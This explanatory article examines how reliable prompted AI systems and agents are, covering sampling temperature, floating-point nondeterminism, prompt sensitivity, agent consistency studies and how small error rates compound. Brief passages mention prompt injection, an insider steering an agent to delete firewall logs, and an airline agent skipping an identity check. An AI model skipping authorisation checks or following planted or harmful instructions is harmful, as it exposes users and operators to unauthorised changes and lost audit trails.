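# How reliable are AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language, and how expected errors decide where they are used

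## What does it mean to call a prompted AI system reliable?

A prompted system is software that runs on a language model and takes its instructions in ordinary language. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, the chat windows on airline websites, and coding tools that change a program after a developer describes the change. Companies also write such instructions, or prompts, into their own products, where customers never see them. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) describes prompting as having become "a load-bearing component of production software" within a few years. A prompted system is reliable if a person or a business can count on it to do its job when it matters. Engineers have studied reliability in aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, but prompted systems add a complication because the same request can produce different responses.

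### How a prompted system works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers run an enormous body of text through it and adjust the numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues, then train it further to follow instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, contrasts these models, which learn their tasks from data, with conventional programs, which rely on hand-written instructions.

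Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "Your refund will arrive within five". The model might give "working" a probability of 60%, "business" 25% and "days" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds. Because each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next round, one different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Here, "working" and "business" lead to the same promise, but "days" may promise the money too soon.

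A prompt steers the model by forming the beginning of the text that the model continues. In an airline's chat window, it would typically include the airline's standing instructions, the customer's question and the conversation so far. An instruction never to promise refunds makes such a promise less likely but not impossible. *Phronix* (2026) calls the model "stateless and stochastic", meaning that it samples afresh on each call and keeps nothing from earlier calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt.

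Tools turn a chatbot into an agent. The prompt lists operations that the system may use, such as searching a mailbox or submitting a form. When the model's output names one of them, the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, illustrates this loop with a business traveller's receipts. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim, which the model could not do without tools. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again.

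Reliability depends partly on how much of this sequence the developer fixes in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which ordinary code sets the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model's output determines the next step. Workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks. Agents suit jobs whose steps nobody can list beforehand, but it is also harder to list what might go wrong in those jobs.

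### The contrast with conventional software

A conventional program is a formal specification, written in a language with a strict grammar and a defined meaning for every statement. The same input normally gives the same output. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares such programs with software that runs on prompts. It finds that the language of prompts is ambiguous and depends on context, and that the system that runs them can return different outputs for the same prompt.

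Errors are also harder to notice in ordinary-language instructions than in formal ones. A spreadsheet formula with a misspelled function name returns an error message. A request to "add up the June trips" returns a figure, whether or not the writer meant to include the trip that began on 30 May. Chen and colleagues note that a language model typically produces some response to a faulty instruction, and that the response may be subtly wrong without any sign of it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra anticipated this problem in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), arguing that formal languages had turned many silly mistakes into error messages, and that the ease of ordinary language lies in "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also suspected that machines taking instructions in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. A great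 many people now use such machines, but his point about hidden mistakes still holds.

Bugs in conventional software usually recur when someone repeats the input, so a developer can reproduce the fault, fix it and confirm the fix. *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024) reports that developers working with prompts have to experiment through rapid, unsystematic trial runs, because the model is opaque and lacks the determinism of most conventional software. A successful run is therefore only one sample of what the prompt can produce.

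### Failure, erroneous action and accidental misuse

The traveller's expense claim can go wrong in several ways. A failure is a run (one complete attempt at one task) that does not deliver what the task required. For example, the agent reads a hotel bill of €189 as €139, and the traveller gets too little back. An erroneous action is a step that the user or operator did not want and would not have approved, such as submitting the claim without the confirmation that company rules demand. Accidental misuse starts with the person, as when a well-meaning employee asks a general chatbot with no access to the company's rules what the nightly hotel cap is, and books a room based on the answer.

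A run can contain an erroneous action and still end well. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so nobody was harmed, but a stranger who guessed a reference could have changed the booking the same way. Whether that run counts as a failure depends on the definition of failure, which Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue must cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. They would also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the matter to a person. Such choices change reliability figures considerably. An agent that hands over a fifth of its cases looks mediocre when measured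 by tasks completed but may look excellent when measured by failures avoided.

Failures also differ in severity, the amount of harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. An office would not treat the two as interchangeable, even though their completion rates are the same.

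All of these are accidents, as distinct from deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes unreliability as a malfunction and treats malicious use as a separate category, according to the summary in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. For agents, Anthropic likewise distinguishes misreading what a user wants from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent processes, such as an incoming email. Accidents and attacks have different causes but can do the same damage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", which the agent then deletes. An honest administrator who typed the same words, meaning only to compress some old files, would lose the same logs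 by accident. Because an attacker looks for an input that causes a failure and then uses it on purpose, the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how the system performs under attack.

### Capability, average accuracy and reliability

People who praise or criticise a prompted system may be judging different properties. Capability is whether the system can do a task at all. Average accuracy, which most benchmarks (standard tests) report, is how often it succeeds over a collection of tasks. Reliability is whether one can count on it to succeed this time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between succeeding under given conditions and succeeding consistently across repeated trials.

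*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how far measures of reliability can diverge for the same agent. In repeated runs of 87 benchmark tasks, an agent using the model Sonnet passed 24 tasks (28%) at least once, but only 12 (13.8%) in all five runs of a sequence. Its average over individual runs was 19.3%. Since only half of the tasks it passed at least once were passed in all five runs, one success did not show that the agent could pass a task consistently. These were hard tasks, and the low scores do not carry over to easier work.

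Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated length of time in stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not transfer directly to agents. It is often unclear what counts as a failure, nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages that an agent will meet, and the surrounding software and data keep changing. Pan and colleagues are more confident that the established methods can be adapted, provided that every claim of reliability comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence. The two views differ less in practice, because on either one "this assistant is 95% reliable" means little unless the tasks, conditions and evidence are specified. Pan and colleagues add that changing a prompt, model or tool can invalidate the evidence,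 so the affected parts need testing again.

Researchers also define "reliability" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves the word for consistent performance over time and repetition, and treats robustness, meaning success under disturbed conditions, separately. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover consistency across repeated runs, robustness to rewording and technical faults, how well a system's stated confidence predicts its success, and the severity of its failures. The broad sense is more useful for anyone running a service, since customers seldom phrase the same request in the same way.

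### Two assistants that are right 90% of the time

Imagine an office with a hundred kinds of routine request and a choice of two AI assistants. The patchy assistant is always right on ninety kinds and always wrong on the other ten, which all involve invoices in foreign currencies. The erratic assistant can handle all hundred kinds but gets each wrong one time in ten, with no pattern. Both are right 90% of the time, and a benchmark that ran each request once would probably score them about the same.

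The office can plan around the patchy assistant. After a few weeks the staff know that it gets foreign invoices wrong, so they give those to a colleague. It handles everything else correctly, which leaves a tenth of the work to do by hand. Setting aside ten kinds of request would not help with the erratic assistant, because it would still fail one time in ten on the other ninety. It may get an invoice right on Monday and the same invoice wrong on Tuesday, so the staff cannot learn from experience which results to distrust and must either check everything or accept the errors.

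The patchy assistant has an advantage because people can see the pattern in its failures. If its failures depended on some obscure feature of an invoice, the staff couldn't sort the work beforehand, and new requests would seem to fail at random. The erratic assistant is more capable, and sometimes that matters more. When a check is quick and dependable, as when automated tests check a program, the office can run a failed task again. If the runs fail independently, two attempts both fail only one time in a hundred, whereas the patchy assistant would fail the same task again. A second attempt helps less once a refund has gone to the wrong customer.

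Real systems show both patterns. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes tests in which Sonnet passed 12 tasks every time, never passed 63, and passed the remaining 12 on some runs but not others.

A system that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so the distinction between accuracy and consistency may fade as models improve. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same research, but they doubt that point is near. For high-stakes work without human review, they think accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictability stopped mattering. That range is their judgement, not a measurement. Below it, an erratic assistant may be quite useful to someone who reads every draft, but unacceptable where its output takes effect without a person checking it. In brainstorming, people ask the same question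 twice because they want different answers.

### From varying outputs to planned deployment

Much official advice on agents is based on the idea that, because outputs vary, whoever deploys a prompted system must expect some failures, even if none appeared in testing, and plan the deployment around them. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly and plan deployments accordingly", and to put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

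Variation alone doesn't establish the first step. "Five working days" and "five business days" are different outputs with the same meaning, and a system that never varied could be wrong in the same way every time. Variation becomes a problem when some of the outputs are right and others are wrong, and only measurement can show how often that happens. Even before anyone measures this, variation weakens the evidence from testing, because a passed test shows only that one of many possible outputs was right.

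How to plan for a system's expected failures depends on how often they happen and how severe they are. Aircraft are allowed to fly even though some failures are expected. Rabanser and colleagues report that aviation certification rules aim to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. An office might accept one misfiled receipt in fifty but refuse a system that pays the wrong supplier once a year.

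## Why does the same request produce different results?

Whether an operator can reduce a system's failures depends partly on why its outputs vary. An airline with a chatbot may be able to change how the software samples tokens, but it cannot make customers phrase their questions alike, and it has little say over when the model's developer releases a new version. Some causes of variation mostly change the wording of an answer, while others can change whether a customer gets a refund.

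### Sampling and temperature

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model first computes a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose only three tokens can follow "Your refund will arrive within five", and "working" scores 3, "business" 2 and "days" 1. Their probabilities depend on the temperature as follows.

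| Temperature | "working" | "business" | "days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At temperature 1, the software draws the risky "days" in about one answer out of eleven, and at 0.5 in about one out of sixty. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. A long answer can still vary at low temperatures above zero. At 0.2, a passage with a hundred choices like this one would use the top-scoring token every time in only about half of runs.

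A lower temperature makes answers more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. If "days" had the highest score, greedy decoding would give every customer the wrong promise. The assistant would no longer vary its answer to the same request, but it would get some requests right and others consistently wrong.

Some newer models don't let developers control the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it and two related sampling settings, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models. OpenRouter describes the same change in the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who sets the temperature to zero on either model still gets the sampling Anthropic has chosen.

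### Numerical differences that remain at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, traces the differences to rounding.

Computers do this arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The order of additions therefore affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, whereas subtracting first gives 0.1. In one demonstration, adding eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals, although their exact sum is zero.

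The order in which a server adds numbers changes mainly because it processes many users' requests together in batches, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the batch's size. A request sent at a busy time therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic from the same request sent at a quiet one, although it isn't mixed with other users' text. A common explanation was that a graphics chip splits a long sum among many cores, and the order of addition might depend on which core finished first. Thinking Machines Lab found that this was not the main problem, since repeating one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time.

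These rounding differences are tiny and change the output only where two tokens have almost equal scores, which is likely to happen somewhere in a long answer. The company gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All thousand runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the model generated the rest of each answer using the wording it had already produced as input.

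Engineers can remove this variation by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. All thousand answers about Feynman were identical after this change, but it slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The average slowdown was 34.35% in SGLang's two faster configurations, compared with 61.5% for the original fix. SGLang can also repeat the same random draws, so that runs at higher temperatures produce exactly the same results. LMSYS still recommended deterministic inference mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The serving program vLLM now has a similar option for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips (vLLM, *Batch invariance*).

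Only the server's operator can turn on such a feature, so customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to do so. Even when it is on, the feature guarantees identical output only for identical input.

### Wording and format

One customer types "Where's my refund?" and another types "Could you check on my refund please". The two messages contain different tokens, so the model computes different probabilities for its reply, even when the arithmetic is repeatable.

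In 2023, Sclar and colleagues measured large swings in performance after superficial changes to a prompt's format. Later work found similar effects. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe four open models whose ranking on multiple-choice science questions completely reversed when the option labels changed from letters to numbers. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write alternative versions of a prompt but cannot predict which will work best, so an operator can't rely on a model to supply the most dependable wording.

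Hua and colleagues suspected, however, that much of the measured sensitivity came from the scoring. Many benchmarks use only the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, or search its text for an expected string. If a new prompt leads the model to write "the second option" when the scoring program is searching for "B", the program marks a correct answer wrong, and the rewording appears to have made the model fail.

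To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve versions of the prompt for each. They used greedy decoding, which rules out random sampling as a cause of different answers. They scored the answers in the conventional way where they could, and also had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Under conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on the science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation was about half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

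Scoring does not have to involve a language model. On mathematics problems, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, the rankings were almost equally stable under both methods. This supports the objection, because it suggests that the problem was rigid scoring rather than a lenient judge. Human annotators also largely agreed with the judge.

The annotators examined 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model's answers to all twelve versions of the prompt. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, while for the other 27%, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. The share with uniform results ranged from 88% on short factual questions to 52% on a set of very difficult science questions.

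A model's average accuracy can stay the same despite many such changes, because a rewording that makes it miss five questions may also make it get five others right. A steady average helps people compare models, but a customer with one question cares whether that answer is right. The 27% is a strict measure, since a question counts as mixed even if eleven of the twelve answers agree, and numerical differences on the server may have caused some of the changes. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. The objection explains away the most extreme figures, but answers still depend somewhat on wording, especially for hard questions. More recent tests of agents, including those by Rabanser and colleagues, measure robustness to rewording separately.

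### Free-form advice in a simulated military crisis

Many requests, unlike multiple-choice questions, have no correct answer and call for a paragraph or more in response, which makes consistency harder to measure. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) examined a case where inconsistency could matter a great deal, a wargame about a fictitious confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The model, which controlled no weapons, had to advise the American president in a short paragraph after Chinese militia boats had harassed a damaged destroyer and fired on a helicopter.

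Earlier wargame studies had asked models to choose from a list of actions, so researchers could count the choices. Shrivastava and colleagues needed to compare free text, so they used BERTScore. In this method, a separate language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and combines the similarities into a single number. After rescaling, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0. The inconsistency score is 1 minus this number, averaged over every pair of responses (190 pairs for a batch of 20).

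Before using the score on the wargame, the researchers checked it on answers to general questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, and rearranging sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the form as similar as possible gave 0.37. They therefore treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

Researchers tested five models in versions available in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They ran 20 simulations of each model at temperature 1, with 20 responses per simulation. All five models' responses varied more than synonyms or rearranged sentences would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

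Two pairs of responses show what the scores mean. A pair from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 0.25 proposed nearly the same three-part plan. In a pair from GPT-4o mini that scored 0.72, one response advised sending more ships to ensure "overwhelming force" in response to hostile acts, and the other advised moving the task force further away. A president who received only one would not know that the same prompt could have produced the other.

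When the researchers continued the crisis with an American ship firing on the militia and causing casualties, responses became more alike, perhaps because a specific incident leaves fewer sensible options than a broad description of a crisis. Replacing the countries' names with colours made no significant difference in most cases. Lowering the temperature made the four OpenAI models less inconsistent, but even at a temperature of 0.2, inconsistency remained above the level expected of texts with the same meaning.

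The last experiment compared rewording with sampling. The researchers wrote two alternatives for every bullet point in the prompt and combined them at random into 20 versions with the same meaning. They ran each version once, at temperature zero, on the OpenAI models. Rewording caused about as much variation as repeating one prompt at temperature 0.2, except in GPT-4, where it caused less. In every model, it caused significantly less variation than sampling at temperature 1, the usual default. These results are weaker than the claim in the study's abstract that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than sampling in most of these models.

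Larger changes to the prompt produced as much variation as sampling at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.8, and more with GPT-3.5 Turbo. These prompts switched to a different crisis, such as one between Greece and Turkey, asked the model to advise the other side, or made its decision final. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the decisions should stay the same because the crises are similar. That is debatable. They acknowledge that a model's knowledge of the different conflicts might affect its advice, and a human adviser might also recommend different things to Greece and to the United States. There is better support for their finding that rewording alone can change free-form advice, even without random sampling.

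The inconsistency score compares whole texts, so an extra detail about allies may affect it more than one crucial word, such as "withdraw". It is not an error rate, because the wargame has no correct answer and two different plans may both be reasonable. The study covers a single type of conflict, and its results for models from 2024 may not hold for current ones.

### Requests that leave requirements unstated

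Some requests leave out details that the system has to fill in, and it may fill them in differently from one run to the next. If a user asks it to "add up the June trips", one run may include a trip that began on 30 May and continued into June, and another may leave it out.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how such gaps affect agents. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The agents could search email, look up contacts, create calendar events and use other simulated tools. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the models. Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

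Yagubyan compared the runs at three levels: the sequence of tools, the arguments (the details the agent passes to each tool), and the wording of the final reply. If one run searches the mailbox, looks up a contact and creates an event, while another skips the contact, the sequences differ by one step out of three and their similarity is 0.67. If two runs create an event on the same date but with different titles, their arguments share one of three distinct details, the date, and score 0.33.

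The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they chose, with an average similarity of 0.87, but less consistent in the arguments they gave those tools, at 0.69. Fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly. Vague requests lowered the consistency of both tools and arguments. Similarity of tool sequences was 0.79 on vague tasks and 0.89 on the others, and consistency of arguments was 0.52 on vague tasks and 0.72 on the others.

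The vagueness of a request and the choice of model each account for roughly 8% of the variation in arguments when Yagubyan's results are put on the same scale. Yagubyan concludes that clearer requests improve consistency more than changing the model does, but the study reports the two effects on different scales, and the result draws on only four vague tasks. Still, an operator can usually add a missing date or spending limit to a prompt much more easily than replace the model.

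The three levels also help separate harmless variation from variation linked to errors. Among task-and-model combinations with very consistent tool sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% among the rest. Consistency of arguments was not significantly related to correctness, since many differences were trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. The final wording almost always differed, so someone testing an agent would learn little from checking whether it repeats its reply word for word, and more from checking the actions it takes.

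However, this result follows partly from how the study scored success. It counted any run that omitted a required tool as incorrect, so the sequence of tools was bound to be linked to the outcome. Differences in arguments can also do harm. When an expense agent enters €139 for a hotel bill of €189, it uses the right tool in the right order, but the traveller still loses €50. Which details can safely vary depends on the task, since a calendar event can have several good titles but a payment has only one correct amount.

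### Long runs, long conversations and updates

Each step of a run feeds into the next, so two runs that begin identically can move further apart as they continue. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined this in about 7,000 recorded runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models attempted 108 realistic tasks three times each, typically with about 20 rounds of tool use. In 22.5% of the model-and-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. It failed all three times in 65% of pairs and succeeded all three times in 12.5%.

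For each task, Lee defined the canonical path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. Lee then compared successes and failures by the same model on the same task, which rules out model ability and task difficulty as explanations. Successful runs stayed closer to the path, but only by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap was not visible in the first half of the run and became statistically significant only at the three-quarter mark. After one step off the path, the next step was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too.

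This does not necessarily conflict with Yagubyan's finding that 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. Yagubyan's tasks needed only a few steps, and the first difference may not be the one that causes a failure. Two agents can begin with different searches and both find the right file. In Lee's data, the choice of the first tool did not predict success.

Lee argues that drifting from the path successful runs take causes failure. The comparison shows that chance within a run affected the outcome, but it doesn't fully establish how. For example, an agent might misread a file, and that mistake might cause both its odd choice of tools and its failure. Even if drift doesn't cause failure, it could help operators decide which runs to restart. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the path, at the three-quarter mark, would raise their success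 rate by 8.8 percentage points. However, an operator would first need enough successful runs of the same task to know the path, and a restart can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

Instructions can also get lost in long conversations. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding software may cut or summarise the oldest messages. Suppose a traveller writes at the start, "Never book me on a flight before noon", and an hour later asks for "the usual flight to Madrid". If the summary omits the first message, the agent may book the 7 a.m. departure. The same request made before the summary would have produced a different booking, with the same model and sampling.

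The same request can produce different results after an update. Some updates cause visible errors. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error to programs that edit earlier parts of a conversation and then send back a later block of the model's reasoning. Other updates change behavior without an error. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one common setting for how much effort Claude models should put into reasoning, then began passing it on to Claude 4.6 and newer models. An application that had included the setting all along could start to behave differently that day, although neither its prompts nor the model had changed.

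### Are the errors of stronger models more random or more systematic?

As models improve, they make fewer errors on a given task, but the remaining errors could come to resemble those of either office assistant. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by dividing error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, the erratic assistant, which gets every kind of request right nine times in ten, has an average score of 0.9. Its bias is 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, and its variance is 0.09. The squared bias and the variance add up to a total error of 0.1, so random variation accounts for 90% of it. The patchy assistant always scores 0 on foreign invoices, so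 its error there is entirely bias.

The researchers call the random share "error-incoherence". They measured it on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The models, all from 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The random share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models often reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had a larger random share but similar accuracy.

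Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The share of errors that were random fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models became larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the target was sooner than they learned to move steadily towards it.

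Critics have objected to the conclusions drawn from these results, particularly about whether advanced AI would consistently pursue an unwanted goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a variance of one in a thousand, and a squared error from bias a thousand times smaller, would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never erred. The office example supports this objection. When answers are simply right or wrong, the random share for a single request equals one minus its failure rate, so a request that fails half the time has a random share of 50%, and one that fails once in a hundred has a share of 99%. Rarer failures can therefore look more random for mathematical reasons alone. However, the study's main measure for multiple-choice questions used probabilities and does not follow this exact rule.

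*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, answers would vary more after long reasoning because of the questions, which would reveal little about the models. The experiments don't rule this out, so they show that long reasoning and random error occur together, but not that one causes the other.

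The mMixture of errors matters to someone deploying a system because different errors need different remedies. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts at the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but bias did not change. Averaging four attempts would cut the variance to a quarter but would not correct a consistent misunderstanding of foreign invoices.

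## How do small error rates add up over many steps and many users?

An airline assistant that gives a wrong answer once in ten thousand conversations could easily pass a few hundred test conversations without a mistake. If it then handles 20,000 conversations a day, the airline should expect about two wrong answers daily. Small error rates also build up within a single job, because an agent that takes a hundred steps can go wrong at any of them.

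### Many requests

Let p be the failure probability, the chance that a single run fails, and let n be the number of requests. Each request adds p to the expected total:

expected failures = n × p

The chance of at least one failure takes another step to work out. A single request succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the requests fail independently, so that one outcome has no bearing on another, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

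chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a million requests will produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one is only about 63%. The average is still 1 because about 26% of such batches contain two or more failures, which offsets the 37% that contain none. For n requests with a small failure probability p, the chance of no failures is close to e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures, np. When that number is three, the chance of no failures is about 5%.

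Users and providers can have very different experiences of the same system. If a system fails once in a million requests, someone who makes ten requests a day has about a 0.4% chance of meeting a failure in a year. A provider with a hundred million such users should expect 365,000 failures in the same year.

The expected number of failures is correct even if failures are linked, but the second formula works only if they are independent. Suppose a million customers ask the same question of a system that always gives the same answer, and that answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The expected number of failures is still 1, but either every customer gets a wrong answer or none does. A faulty update can similarly cause thousands of errors in an afternoon after months of good service. An office that can correct one misfiled receipt a week may not cope with fifty on the same day.

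### Many steps

If a run has s steps, each step fails independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the run, then:

chance that the run succeeds = (1 − p)ˢ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 90% of ten-step runs, 37% of hundred-step runs and almost no thousand-step runs. The chance of at least one failure is the same across a hundred separate requests, but a single failure there still leaves 99 satisfied customers. When the hundred steps are linked, it may leave nothing usable.

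Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the longest run that a system can complete with a chosen probability of success, q:

longest run = ln(q) / ln(1 − p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a score on single steps, but lets the system complete jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Jobs must be shorter if they need a higher chance of success. At 99% accuracy per step, a system can complete only 22 steps with an 80% chance of success, and just one step with a 99% chance.

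In most businesses, errors add up over both steps and users. If an agent processes 1,000 expense claims a month, with 20 steps per claim and one error per thousand steps, about 2% of claims will go wrong, or 20 a month.

### Hard jobs, repairs and early slips

The formula for steps applies the same error rate to every step, but errors tend to cluster on hard jobs. Suppose a firm gives an agent jobs of a hundred steps each. Half are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%. The average is 1% per step, so by the formula, 37% of jobs would succeed. But 90% of the easy jobs and 15% of the hard ones would succeed, or 53% overall, because many of the errors would occur in jobs that had already failed because of an earlier error.

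Agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of them before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps do harm and 90% of hundred-step runs succeed. Catching an error usually requires some sign of it, such as a failed software test or a total that doesn't match. An agent that enters €139 for a €189 hotel bill may get no such sign.

Other mistakes make later ones more likely. Lee saw signs of this in agents' choice of tools, and Sinha and colleagues tested it directly with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

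The seven models in this test had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and answered without first writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. With no wrong answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone did some damage. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters did well after a long, correct history, but they also did worse after one with mistakes. A likely reason is that the most natural continuation of a text full of wrong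 sums is another wrong sum. Deleting the earlier turns reduced the problem, but telling the model to check its answers did not fully solve it.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do longer jobs in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and any single error made the final answer wrong, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one error per 10,000 steps, and Gemini's about one per 540.

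These models date from 2025, and addition is an unusually forgiving task because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups. The experiment is better evidence that assuming a constant error rate can be wrong than of how many steps today's agents can complete.

### METR's time horizons

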